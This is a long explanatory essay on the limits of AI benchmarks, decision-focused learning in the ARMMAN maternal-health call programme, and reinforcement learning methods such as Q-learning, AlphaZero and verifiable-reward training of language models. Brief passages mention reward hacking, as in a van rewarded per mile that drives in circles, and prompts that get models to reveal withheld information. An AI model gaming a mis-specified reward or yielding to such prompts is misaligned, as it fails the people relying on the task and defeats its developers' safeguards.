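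When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, in English and in machine translations. The model scored 85.5% in English, 77.5% in Welsh and 62.0% in Telugu. Telugu has more than 80 million speakers and Welsh has under a million, so the number of speakers is a poor guide to how well a model will do in a language. Translation errors may also have lowered the scores. OpenAI later paid professional translators for a version in 14 languages, on which GPT-5 scored about 91% in Spanish and 81% in Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria. The gap had narrowed, but picking one of four answers is easier than writing good Yoruba, and Yoruba has far more text than most of the world's 7,000 languages.

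These models also learn from far more language than children do. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age twelve, while GPT-3, in 2020, was trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), thousands of times as much. People learn even rare languages well from the conversations around them.

### Remaining details or missing understanding?

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks failures like these reflect a general difference between AI systems and people. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), she argues that a person's skill at one task is a good guide to their skill at related tasks. Anyone who can do advanced mathematics, for example, can also do a primary-school sum. This does not hold for AI systems, which may answer a question correctly in one wording and fail in another that a person would consider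 equivalent, or write a confident summary of a book that does not exist.

In one of her examples, which comes from researchers at Apple, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the fruit is irrelevant, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190, but models tended to subtract the five. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse when problems included such remarks.

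Mitchell also thinks benchmarks hide these weaknesses. They usually count correct answers without testing whether the model still succeeds after a small change, or whether it succeeded for a good reason. In a 2018 study, a network that classified skin lesions very accurately was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors more often measure the suspicious ones. She traces the weaknesses to the way models learn, which is by passively predicting text, while a child moves about, tries things and cares what happens. Mitchell concludes that if these systems have an internal model of the world, it is unlike ours.

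Sutskever, one of the three researchers behind the 2012 ImageNet network, has made statements that support each side of this argument. In 2023 he said that a network that predicts text accurately is learning a model of the world, including people's hopes and motives. In late 2025 he said that such models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that this was very fundamental.

The recent scores weaken part of Mitchell's case. In January 2026 BabyVision looked like good evidence that models lacked visual abilities that people acquire in early childhood. By August a small model without tools had passed the best January score by 16 points, so the January gap was not a permanent limit of the method. Several of Mitchell's examples are also old by the standards of the field. The skin classifier is from 2018, and a model from September 2026 might not make the mistake of subtracting the five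 small kiwis.

But higher scores do not resolve her main objection, which is about what happens when the questions change. Developers might have closed the BabyVision gap by training models on many mazes and tangled lines. If so, the models would fall behind again on the next unfamiliar kind of puzzle. Fu and colleagues found something similar with clocks. The low ZeroBench scores are weaker evidence of the same problem, because its makers deliberately looked for puzzles that models could not do.

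Researchers could settle more of this with an experiment than with another leaderboard. They could train a model on some kinds of clock and maze, test it on kinds that neither it nor its developers had seen, and compare the drop in its score with the drop for people. If the drops were similar, it would be hard to argue that the model lacked some general understanding that people have. Until someone does this with the newest models, Mitchell's claim that they generalise worse than people seems more likely than not. Her explanation, that they lack a body and motives, is much less certain. The Qwen result shows that ordinary training can remove at least some of the failures.

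### Which tests each task passes

AI systems recognise everyday objects as well as people do. Whether they are reliable enough depends on the use. Stanford HAI reports that Waymo's taxis, which have to recognise pedestrians and traffic lights, make about 450,000 driverless trips a week. So far, though, driverless services operate mostly in good weather and with staff who can take over remotely. In medicine, Mitchell points out that there is a shortage of radiologists ten years after Hinton said, in 2016, that hospitals should stop training them. Image recognition also fails on adversarial inputs. Researchers have known since 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give a completely different label, and no theory predicts which photographs a network will get wrong.

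Speech recognition matches people on clear telephone calls in English, but it is less dependable for some groups of speakers. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from five large companies on interviews with Americans and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Newer systems may well have narrowed that difference, but a company should measure it on its own customers before relying on the published average.

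Basic visual skills, such as reading dials and following lines, are not mature in any of the five senses of the word. The best models come close to adults on BabyVision when they use Python, but one public test is weak evidence. Progress was also unpredictable, since larger Qwen models did only slightly better than smaller ones in January and a small one overtook them all in August.

Language processing in English does at least as well as people on the older tests. Its everyday reliability varies widely across tasks, which range from reading a delivery note to stating the law. It fails on adversarial inputs, because people still find prompts that make a model give information its developers trained it to withhold. Kalai and colleagues offer a theory of why models can be expected to make some false statements, but users can't use it to identify which statements are false.

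Language comes closest to improving predictably. The loss in next-word prediction falls by a roughly constant percentage each time developers double the training data, as long as the model grows too. Researchers at Baidu found similar curves for images and speech in 2017. OpenAI reported that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, though it published the forecast and the result together. Such a forecast covers only how well the model will predict text on average, not particular skills such as reading a clock.

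## From a good prediction to a good decision

A company that routes vans usually uses two programs. The first predicts how long each road will take. The second is an optimiser, which searches for the best plan within given limits, and it picks the route with the shortest predicted total time. Researchers call this method predict-then-optimise. Perfect predictions would always lead to the best route, but when predictions are imperfect, a more accurate model sometimes leads to a worse route.

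### How the more accurate model can choose worse

Suppose route A takes 10 minutes and route B takes 12, and two models predict these times. The table includes each model's mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between its predictions and the true times.

| Model | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Mean squared error | Route chosen | Minutes lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
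| Model 1 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 1.22 | B | 2 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 20 | 44.5 | A | 0 |

Model 1's predictions are off by at most 1.2 minutes, but those errors put the routes in the wrong order. Model 2's predictions are off by 5 and 8 minutes, yet the van still takes the right route because the errors exaggerate the real difference between the routes.

The two minutes that Model 1 loses are its decision regret, which is how much worse the chosen action turns out than the best action would have been. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed training models to reduce this regret instead of the prediction error. Their loss is:

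SPO loss = c·w(ĉ) − c·w(c)

Here c is the list of true costs and ĉ is the list of predicted costs. The optimiser picks the plan w(ĉ) using the predicted costs, and would pick w(c) using the true ones. Each plan is a list with a 1 for each road it uses and a 0 for each road it doesn't. The first term is therefore the true cost of the chosen plan, and the second is the lowest possible cost. For Model 1, the loss is 12 − 10 = 2. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) still builds on this definition.

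A model with no regret may be useless for anything else. Doubling all its predictions would leave the regret unchanged, so nothing in this loss keeps the predictions realistic. The company couldn't use Model 2 to tell a customer when the van will arrive. If route A closed and the alternative to B was a route C, known to take 14 minutes, Model 2 would choose C and lose two minutes, while Model 1 would correctly choose B.

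### Training on regret

A training program adjusts a network's weights by following the slope of the loss, but a small change in a prediction usually leaves the regret unchanged. If Model 1's prediction for route A falls from 11.2 to 11.1 minutes, the model still picks B, which takes two minutes longer than A. The regret stays at 2 until the prediction drops below 11.0, and then it jumps to 0. The regret's slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so it gives no direction for adjusting the weights.

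*Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, points out that this problem affects every linear program, the standard form for business problems such as allocating resources. A linear program always has a best solution at one of a finite number of corner points, so as the predictions change, the chosen plan stays the same and then suddenly switches.

One way round the problem is a surrogate loss, a substitute that has a useful slope. Elmachtoub and Grigas derived this one:

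SPO+ loss = max[(c − 2ĉ)·w] + 2ĉ·w(c) − c·w(c)

The maximum is over every plan w that the constraints allow. The SPO+ loss is never lower than the regret, and it is convex in the predictions, so training a linear model can't get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

With the two routes above and predictions a and b, the formula simplifies to max(0, 2 + 2(a − b)). Model 1 has a loss of 2.4, which falls if a falls or b rises. One gradient descent step with a step size of 0.1 would change its predictions to 11.0 and 11.2, switching it to route A. The loss is zero when b exceeds a by at least a minute, as it does for Model 2.

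Differentiable optimisation instead keeps the regret and makes the optimiser's choice gradual. For example, a softmax can turn the predicted times into shares, giving the shorter time the larger share. Model 1 would then give route B 55% and route A 45%, for an average regret of 1.10 minutes. If its prediction for A fell by 0.1, the average regret would fall to 1.05, so the slope is no longer zero. Other methods add random noise to the predictions, solve the problem many times and average the plans. In *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline*, Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe (2018) extended this kind of training to combinatorial problems, where the optimiser chooses among separate options, such as which customers to visit. They found that it often led to better decisions even though the predictions were less accurate by the usual measures.

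Researchers call all of these methods decision-focused learning. They need a lot of computation, because the training program has to solve the optimisation problem for every example on every pass through the data. Mandi and colleagues also note that almost all of the methods assume that only the costs are uncertain. If the company also has to predict how many parcels will fit in a van, a wrong prediction can produce a plan that the driver can't carry out. The plan's regret is then undefined unless someone specifies what the driver does with the leftover parcels.

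### When decision-focused training helps

Elmachtoub and Grigas compared the methods on simulated journeys across a grid with 40 roads. They used linear models to predict the travel times from five pieces of information, and varied how curved the true relationship was. When it was straight or nearly so, ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared prediction error, did about as well as SPO+, and slightly better when the data were noisy. As the relationship became more curved, SPO+ did better than least squares. Random forests, a flexible method that averages many decision trees, matched SPO+ with 5,000 training examples but generally did worse with 100 or 1,000. Simulated investment choices among 50 assets showed a similar pattern.

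The theory is consistent with this. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit them, least squares also leads to the best decisions on average. Decision-focused training helps mainly when the model is too simple to be right everywhere, because it then puts the errors where they do least harm. SPO+ also has a guarantee of good decisions, but the proof assumes that costs vary symmetrically around their average. Travel times probably don't, since a van on a ten-minute route can be an hour late but not an hour early.

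### Phone calls to mothers in India

The best evidence from outside simulations comes from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line, and 22% drop out within three months. A live call from a health worker can encourage a woman to keep listening, but staff can call only a few hundred women a week. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-year project to choose whom to call. ARMMAN has used the resulting system since April 2022 to serve more than 350,000 mothers.

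The system treats the problem as a restless multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A player can pull only a few machines at a time, and the machines are "restless" because their condition changes even when nobody pulls them. Each woman corresponds to one machine. She counts as engaged in a week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. Her chance of being engaged next week depends on whether she is engaged now and whether she gets a call, so the model needs four probabilities for each woman.

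Calculating the best schedule exactly is impractical for thousands of women, so the system ranks them by a score called the Whittle index, and the staff call those at the top. A woman's index is the smallest bonus that, if the planner received it for not calling her, would make not calling as good as calling. If only the next week mattered, this would be how much a call raises her chance of listening. A woman who is almost certain to drop out can therefore rank low if a call would make no difference.

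In the two-stage version, a neural network learns to predict the four probabilities from details such as age, income and education, and a program then calculates the index. The decision-focused version trains the same network to increase the amount of listening that the resulting call schedule is expected to produce. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2023) made this training possible by showing how to differentiate through the ranking.

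Two randomised trials measured engagement drops, roughly the weeks of listening lost as women's interest declines. Each trial compared its methods with a group that received no live calls.

| Trial | How the staff chose whom to call | Reduction in engagement drops | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23,003 women, 7 weeks | Taking turns | 5% | No (p = 0.74) |
| 23,003 women, 7 weeks | Two-stage | 32% | Yes (p = 0.044) |
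| 9,000 women, 10 weeks | Two-stage | 10% | No |
| 9,000 women, 10 weeks | Decision-focused | 31% | Yes |

*Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Maternal and Child Health* (Verma, Mate and colleagues, 2023) reported the second trial. Each group had 3,000 women, and staff scheduled 300 calls a week for the first six weeks in each of the two groups that received calls. Compared with no calls, the decision-focused schedule prevented 560 drops and the two-stage schedule prevented 181. That is about one extra week of listening for every three calls with the decision-focused schedule, and one for every ten with the two-stage schedule.

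ARMMAN's *research monitoring evaluation model* says that decision-focused learning outperformed the two-stage method. That is probably right, but the significance results in the table are weak support for it, because one method can differ significantly from the no-call group while the other doesn't, even if the gap between the two methods is due to chance. The two-stage method's result also fell from 32% in one trial to 10% in the next, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The evidence that choosing women by computer works better than taking turns is also only suggestive. In the first trial, the two-stage group had 28% fewer drops than the group whose members took turns, but the p-value was 0.098, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

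The decision-focused method's advantage may come from the rarity of live calls in its training data. The data covered 19,944 women, but only 3% of the recorded week-to-week changes followed a live call. A network trained for overall accuracy on such data learns mainly how women behave without a call, while the ranking depends on the difference a call makes.

A much larger trial tested whether the calls also improved health. In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 34,453 women into a group eligible for calls and a control group. They ran the ranking on both groups but made calls only in the first. They then compared the women selected in each group, using an approach developed in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (2024). They received survey responses from 701 women in the first group and 850 in the control group.

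In the first two of the three cohorts, 30.6% of the women who had received a call were still taking calcium after the birth, compared with 24.4% of the controls (p = 0.041). For iron, the figures were 28.3% and 23.4% (p = 0.098). Scores on a question about the baby's birth weight rose from 76.6% to 83.6% (p = 0.008), which Dasgupta and colleagues interpreted as better knowledge. However, the survey counted only answers of 2.5 kg or more as correct, so a mother who accurately reported a smaller baby would have been marked wrong.

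The paper's conclusion that AI-targeted calls improve health behaviour is stronger than these results support. Only two of the 22 listed questions had p-values below 0.05, and about one would be expected to by chance. The third cohort showed no significant difference. The trial also had no group that received calls without the ranking, so any benefit may have come from the calls rather than from the choice of whom to call.

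The comparison was not fully random either. About 23% of the women selected for a call didn't answer it, and the researchers left them out of the survey. The researchers couldn't leave out the matching women in the control group, because nobody had called them. Women who answer calls from health workers may be more likely to take their calcium. An earlier survey, the *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024), kept the women who didn't answer and did not establish a significant effect.

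### What past records leave out

Every method so far learns from records of what happened under past decisions. The company or charity needs to know what would have happened under different decisions, and more accurate predictions of the recorded outcomes may not help.

One reason is confounding, in which something affects both the decision and the outcome. Suppose health workers call 100 women who sound bored, only 30 of whom would listen the next week without a call. After the calls, 50 of them listen, so the calls raise listening by 20 percentage points. But 80 of the 100 women the workers didn't call listen that week, so in the records the calls seem to reduce listening by 30 points. A model trained on these records would recommend fewer calls, and more records of the same kind would reduce the model's uncertainty without correcting the error. Adding the women's boredom to the data would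 fix this, but the workers may not have recorded it.

The records can also omit some outcomes. A judge deciding on bail wants to know whether a defendant would return to court if released, but the records include this outcome only for defendants whom judges released. This is called the selective labels problem, because past decisions determined which cases have a recorded outcome, or label. Suppose judges release calm young defendants and detain agitated ones, who are more likely to miss court, and the files don't mention anyone's manner. A model trained on the released defendants will then underestimate how often the detained ones would miss court.

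Jon Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem in a 2018 study of bail in New York City. Cases reached judges roughly at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. The researchers started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they knew. They let an algorithm choose which of these people to detain until it was as strict as the stricter judges, then compared its results with theirs. The method can't test an algorithm that releases people whom even the lenient judges detained, because nobody knows what those people would have done if released.

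Decision-focused training doesn't remove either problem. ARMMAN's version estimates the value of a new call schedule from weeks in which the old schedule made the same choices, so there is little data where the two rarely agree. The old choices may also have come from an earlier model. According to *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (2023), the model in the May 2022 trial was trained on data from the January 2022 trial, whose model had been trained on data from an April 2021 trial. If the first model seldom selected a certain kind of woman for a call, later models have few examples of how such women respond. Making some calls at random would supply the missing examples, but some of those calls would go to women who don't need them.

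### Language models that write the problem down

Before an optimiser can run, someone has to write down the available choices, the quantity to minimise and the constraints. Language models can now do part of this work. In a system that Nikhil Behari and colleagues published in 2024, a health official describes in ordinary words which women should get priority. A language model turns this description into a reward in computer code, which the bandit method then optimises. Verma and colleagues list this as an extension of the ARMMAN project, but Behari's team tested it only in simulation.

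In 2025 Yitian Chen and colleagues trained language models to formulate optimisation problems using a verifiable reward. A standard optimiser ran each formulation, and the model earned a reward if the formulation worked and gave the known answer. A company's new problem has no known answer to check against. If the model omits a limit on drivers' hours, for example, the optimiser will still return a plan, but the plan may exceed that limit.

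Language models can also write the decision rule. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) repeatedly uses language models to revise a program and keeps the versions that score best on an automatic test. Google says one rule AlphaEvolve found, for assigning jobs to the company's computers, recovers 0.7% of its worldwide computing capacity on average. The engineers could test each new rule by replaying past workloads in a simulator, because a computing job needs the same memory whichever machine it runs on. ARMMAN can't replay a past week like this, because its records don't show how a woman who received no call would have responded to one.

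## Learning to act over many steps

ARMMAN's four-probability model of each woman is a small Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of sequential decision-making. It lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state, and the reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so any history that matters has to be included in the state, such as a van's mileage since its last service.

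### Three states by hand

Suppose a company has a van that is sound, worn or broken. A day's driving earns £190 and leaves a sound van worn. If the company drives a worn van, it has a 50% chance of being broken the next morning; otherwise it stays worn. A service is free and makes the van sound, but takes a day. Repairing a broken van also takes a day and costs £400. The company values £1 tomorrow at 90p today, so its discount factor, γ, is 0.9.

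The value of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward that the best policy earns from there. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s:

V(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)]

Here r is today's reward, P is the probability of each next state s′, and Σ adds up over those states.

We can solve this example by guessing a policy and checking it. If the company always services a worn van, then V(sound) = 190 + 0.9 × V(worn), and V(worn) = 0.9 × V(sound). Together these give V(sound) = 190 / 0.19 = £1,000 and V(worn) = £900. A broken van is worth −400 + 0.9 × 1,000 = £500.

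Driving a worn van for one more day would earn £190 immediately, but its long-run value would be 190 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 900 + 0.5 × 500) = £820, £80 less than the £900 from servicing it. Servicing a sound van would be worth £900, less than the £1,000 from driving it. No change of action helps, so the guess was right.

A computer can instead start with every value at zero and apply the equation repeatedly until the values settle. This requires knowing all the probabilities and listing every state, but 20 such vans together have about 3.5 billion states. Reinforcement learning is used when the probabilities are unknown or there are too many states to list.

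### Why learning by trial is hard

A reinforcement learner has to find out which actions work, whereas a supervised learner is given the right answers. For example, a lock might open only after 20 correct choices between left and right, with no sign of progress before then. It would have 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations, so random guessing would open it about once in a million attempts. At ten seconds an attempt, that would take four months on average.

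If the lock clicked after each correct choice, the agent would need at most 20 failed attempts, because each wrong choice would reveal the right one. Engineers often add rewards for partial progress for this reason, but a badly chosen reward can mislead the agent. For example, a van rewarded for every mile would drive in circles. Even with a well-chosen reward, the agent must sometimes try actions that look worse than the best one it has found so far.

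A van's result at the end of the day doesn't show which choices to change, whereas a lock that opens confirms the whole combination. Researchers call the problem of working out which choices affected a result the credit assignment problem. Averaging results over many days helps, but slowly.

The data also change as the policy changes, because the policy determines what the agent sees. A classifier's predictions, by contrast, don't change the photographs in its training set. If a van gets stuck at roadworks and the policy then avoids that road, the company won't find out when the roadworks end. Changing the policy can also make old estimates wrong, since the value of reaching a junction at noon depends on what the van does afterwards.

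### Learning values and learning policies

Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state, written Q(s, a), and corrects the estimate after every trial:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The step size α controls how far each trial moves the estimate. Suppose the company doesn't know how often worn vans break, and estimates that driving one is worth £900. Its other estimates are correct, and α is 0.1. It drives the van, earns £190, and the van breaks. This trial gives a value of 190 + 0.9 × 500 = £640, so the estimate falls by a tenth of the difference, to £874. If the van had survived, the trial would have given £1,000 and the estimate would have risen to £910. Over many trials the estimate settles around £820, the figure from the Bellman equation.

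Q-learning deals with delayed rewards by passing value backwards. Once the agent learns that a state is valuable, the actions that lead to it gain value too. With a table of estimates, the method reaches the right values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and gradually reduces the learning rate α. Large problems need a neural network instead of a table, as in DeepMind's 2015 system for Atari video games. The guarantee no longer holds in general for these networks, because correcting one estimate changes others.

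Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The agent tries an action and calculates its advantage, which is how much better the result was than expected. The training program then changes the network's weights in proportion to the advantage times the gradient of ln π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives action a in state s. This makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

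One lucky day could distort the policy, so a common version called proximal policy optimization limits each update. With a limit of 20%, the probability of an action that did well can rise from 10% to 12%, but raising it further doesn't improve the training objective until the agent has collected new data.

### Planning with a model

An agent that can predict the results of its actions can compare plans before it acts. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) did this in chess, shogi and Go, and reached a superhuman level with no prior knowledge except the rules. Its neural network has two outputs for each position, a probability for every legal move and an estimate of who will win, between −1 and 1. A search then explores possible continuations, at each step following the move with the highest score:

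score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all moves, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. Move A has P = 0.6, 80 tries and an average of 0.10, so it scores 0.17. Move B has P = 0.3, 14 tries and an average of 0.05, so it scores 0.25. The search tries B next because A's average is only slightly higher and B has been tried much less.

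AlphaZero plays against itself, generally choosing the moves its search tried most. It then trains its neural network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game. The search usually plays better than the network alone, so copying it improves the network, which in turn improves the next search.

This method needs an exact simulator. The rules of chess provide one, but there is none for city traffic. MuZero (2019), also from DeepMind, learns its own model. It turns the current position into a list of numbers and predicts how an action would change the list and what reward would follow. The list only has to include what matters for planning, not the whole board. MuZero matched AlphaZero in the three board games and also learned to play 57 Atari games.

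DreamerV3 (2023), by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, trains its policy on imagined sequences of events inside a learned model, so it needs no search when it acts. It learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was also the first system to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. Collecting diamonds requires making a series of tools, and the system received a reward at each of 12 milestones along the way. A learned model can be wrong, and an agent that practises inside it may learn plans that work only there.

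### Learning from records alone

Offline reinforcement learning uses existing records, without new trials. Q-learning can run on old records, but because it chooses the action with the highest estimate, it can favour actions whose value it has overestimated. Suppose the records show that the usual route earns £100 a day. Ten other routes, which no van has taken, would each earn £90, but the estimates for them are off by up to £30 either way. If the errors are spread evenly, the highest of the ten estimates will average about £115, so the program will usually choose that route over the usual one, even though it earns less.

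A company that could try the new route would soon correct the estimate, but offline the error remains and spreads to the estimates for every state that leads to that route. Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, lowers the estimates for actions that the records don't contain. Other methods keep the new policy close to the old one. Both approaches reduce the risk that the new policy will perform worse than expected, but they may also rule out an improvement that nobody has tried.

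### Verifiable rewards for language models

A language model that started from random text would face a far harder problem than the lock, because it chooses from its whole vocabulary at every step. Developers solve most of this problem by first training the model on documents, so that it already writes plausible answers, some of which are right. They then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

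To decide which answers to encourage, many developers use group-relative policy optimization, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each gets a score relative to the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

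This method doesn't need a second network to estimate the expected result, but its credit assignment is crude because every word in an answer gets the same score. When a correct solution contains a pointless detour, training makes the detour more likely too.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it better at using those it already had. They compared models before and after training by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

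The number of attempts allowed per problem, k, can change which model scores higher. Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each problem in a test, while the trained model has an 80% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model is expected to solve 40% of the problems and the base model 5%. With 128 attempts, the base model is expected to solve 99.9% of them at least once and the trained model 50%.

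Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they trained a model with 7 billion weights using group-relative scoring. The table gives the model's scores on two sets of mathematics problems that were not in its reinforcement learning data.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
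| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

In another comparison, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition at least once, while the trained model solved 19 of those 23. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it solved and usually found at least one valid solution, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain its success. They also found that distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger model's written solutions, raised the whole pass@k curve.

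They concluded that the training adds no fundamentally new reasoning and that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones when each gets many attempts at a problem. But in their own tests of six training algorithms, all six trained models beat the base model at 256 attempts on MATH500, and three did on Omni-MATH. The loss of range is clearest after long training. Their claim that the base model already contains all the trained model's reasoning also rests partly on an analysis of answers to just two problems.

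Other experiments have given mixed results. *Beyond Pass@1* (2025) reports that ordinary training beat the base model on competition problems at every number of attempts up to 1,024, but fell behind on MATH500 when the number of attempts was large. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its evidence for sharpening "decisive", but the score at 64 attempts fell only from 66.7% to 63.3%, which would be a single problem on a test of 30.

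Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model may have learned something new even if its pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts, falls. Training typically samples eight answers per problem. If one of them is right, the estimated chance of success is 1 in 8, so 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. Further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it makes the model's answers more alike. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data in their experiment, the one-attempt score rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

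Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. With group-relative scoring, the model would learn nothing from those problems, but this method gives every wrong answer a reward of −1, so the model still learns what to avoid. During ordinary training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times also became solvable, although more problems stopped being solvable.

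That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. A problem that seemed impossible for the model may only have been one it was unlikely to solve. The training result is harder to attribute to chance or another cause.

The losses seem to come mainly from problems that the base model rarely solves, according to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026). If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight answers has about an 8% chance of including a correct one. Most groups therefore contain no correct answer to reinforce, while training on other problems changes the model's behaviour.

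The new abilities a model gains from reinforcement learning may depend on what it can already do. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement learning produced new combinations of skills only when the model had already learned the separate skills. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar consensus that the training improves what a model does well but may produce new behaviour at the edge of its competence.

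Part of the dispute is about what "new" means. An untrained AlphaZero gives some probability to every legal move, so with enough attempts it would eventually play a perfect game by chance. Judged by pass@k with unlimited attempts, its training therefore taught it nothing. The question makes sense only for a realistic number of attempts. Within a few hundred, the standard training of small models mostly makes existing solutions more reliable. That is still valuable, because a user who asks for one answer cares more about the rise from 10% to 28% than about the best of 256 attempts.

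### Nim

Nim is a children's game with a simple winning rule that is hard for systems like AlphaZero to learn. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

If the heap sizes are written in binary, one above another, a player who leaves an even number of 1s in every column can always win. If the heaps hold 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, the winning move is to remove the whole heap of nine. The remaining heaps are 001, 011, 101 and 111 in binary, with four 1s in the units column and two in each of the others. The opponent's next move must make at least one column odd, and the first player can then make them all even again.

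Parity problems, which ask whether a count is odd or even, are difficult for neural networks because no part of the input is informative alone. Seeing half a chessboard usually gives some clue about who is winning, but if one Nim heap is hidden, the others may give none.

*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) describes training an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. The network correctly predicted which player was winning in about 90% of positions with five heaps, just over 60% with six, and about 50% with seven, which is no better than chance. From the opening position with seven heaps, the program failed to find any of the three winning moves even after 4 million simulations, although the game has only 645,120 positions.

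Zhou and Riis distinguish a "champion", which wins from the normal starting position, from an "expert", which finds the best move in any position. This resembles the difference between a weak and a strong solution of draughts. Their program for five-heap Nim found the winning first move, but in one later position it gave 97.4% of its probability to a losing move, and 4 million simulations didn't correct the mistake.

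To find the cause, they changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps, and good play no longer depended on parity. The program then learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training. They also replaced the network with a lookup table in the original five-heap game, which roughly doubled the accuracy of the program's move choices. This supports their view that the network was the main problem. But the table did not improve the program's accuracy in evaluating who was winning, even though that also depends on parity. They ran both checks only on five heaps, while the worst failures came with seven.

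The results also depend on what information the network receives. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, a page on Riis's later work, reports that a network that also receives the previous position can learn a local rule for restoring the balance. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026), a version with an extra training signal made all 12 of the winning side's moves correctly in a game of Chomp, which belongs to the same mathematical family as Nim. One game isn't enough to show expert play, but it suggests that changes to the training can help. Zhou and Riis do not claim that AlphaZero could never master Nim.

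### The "Era of Experience"

David Silver, who led the AlphaZero project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think learning from experience will become the main source of progress. Their paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) argues that systems trained on human writing will run short of useful new data and can't easily go beyond what people already know. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), which introduces a talk by Sutton, describes a shift towards systems that learn from their own interactions and observations.

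Silver and Sutton's examples include AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks each step. Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn over months or years and to take rewards from measurable results, such as a user's heart rate or exam marks. Yue and colleagues have doubts about current training, but they also see longer interaction with an environment as a promising way to produce new reasoning.

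AlphaProof could fail millions of times without hurting anyone, but CAIDA's objection about crashing drones applies wherever mistakes do serious damage and there is no realistic simulator. Some decisions can't be repeated at all. In 2012 the US Congress ordered a reallocation of broadcast spectrum. CAIDA says little relevant data existed because nobody had done this before. The broadcasters also kept their valuations secret. The auction's designers tested their plans on simulated bidders, so the tests were only as good as their assumptions about how real bidders would behave. The auction raised $20 billion, and its success came from analysis and simulation rather than trial and error in the real world.

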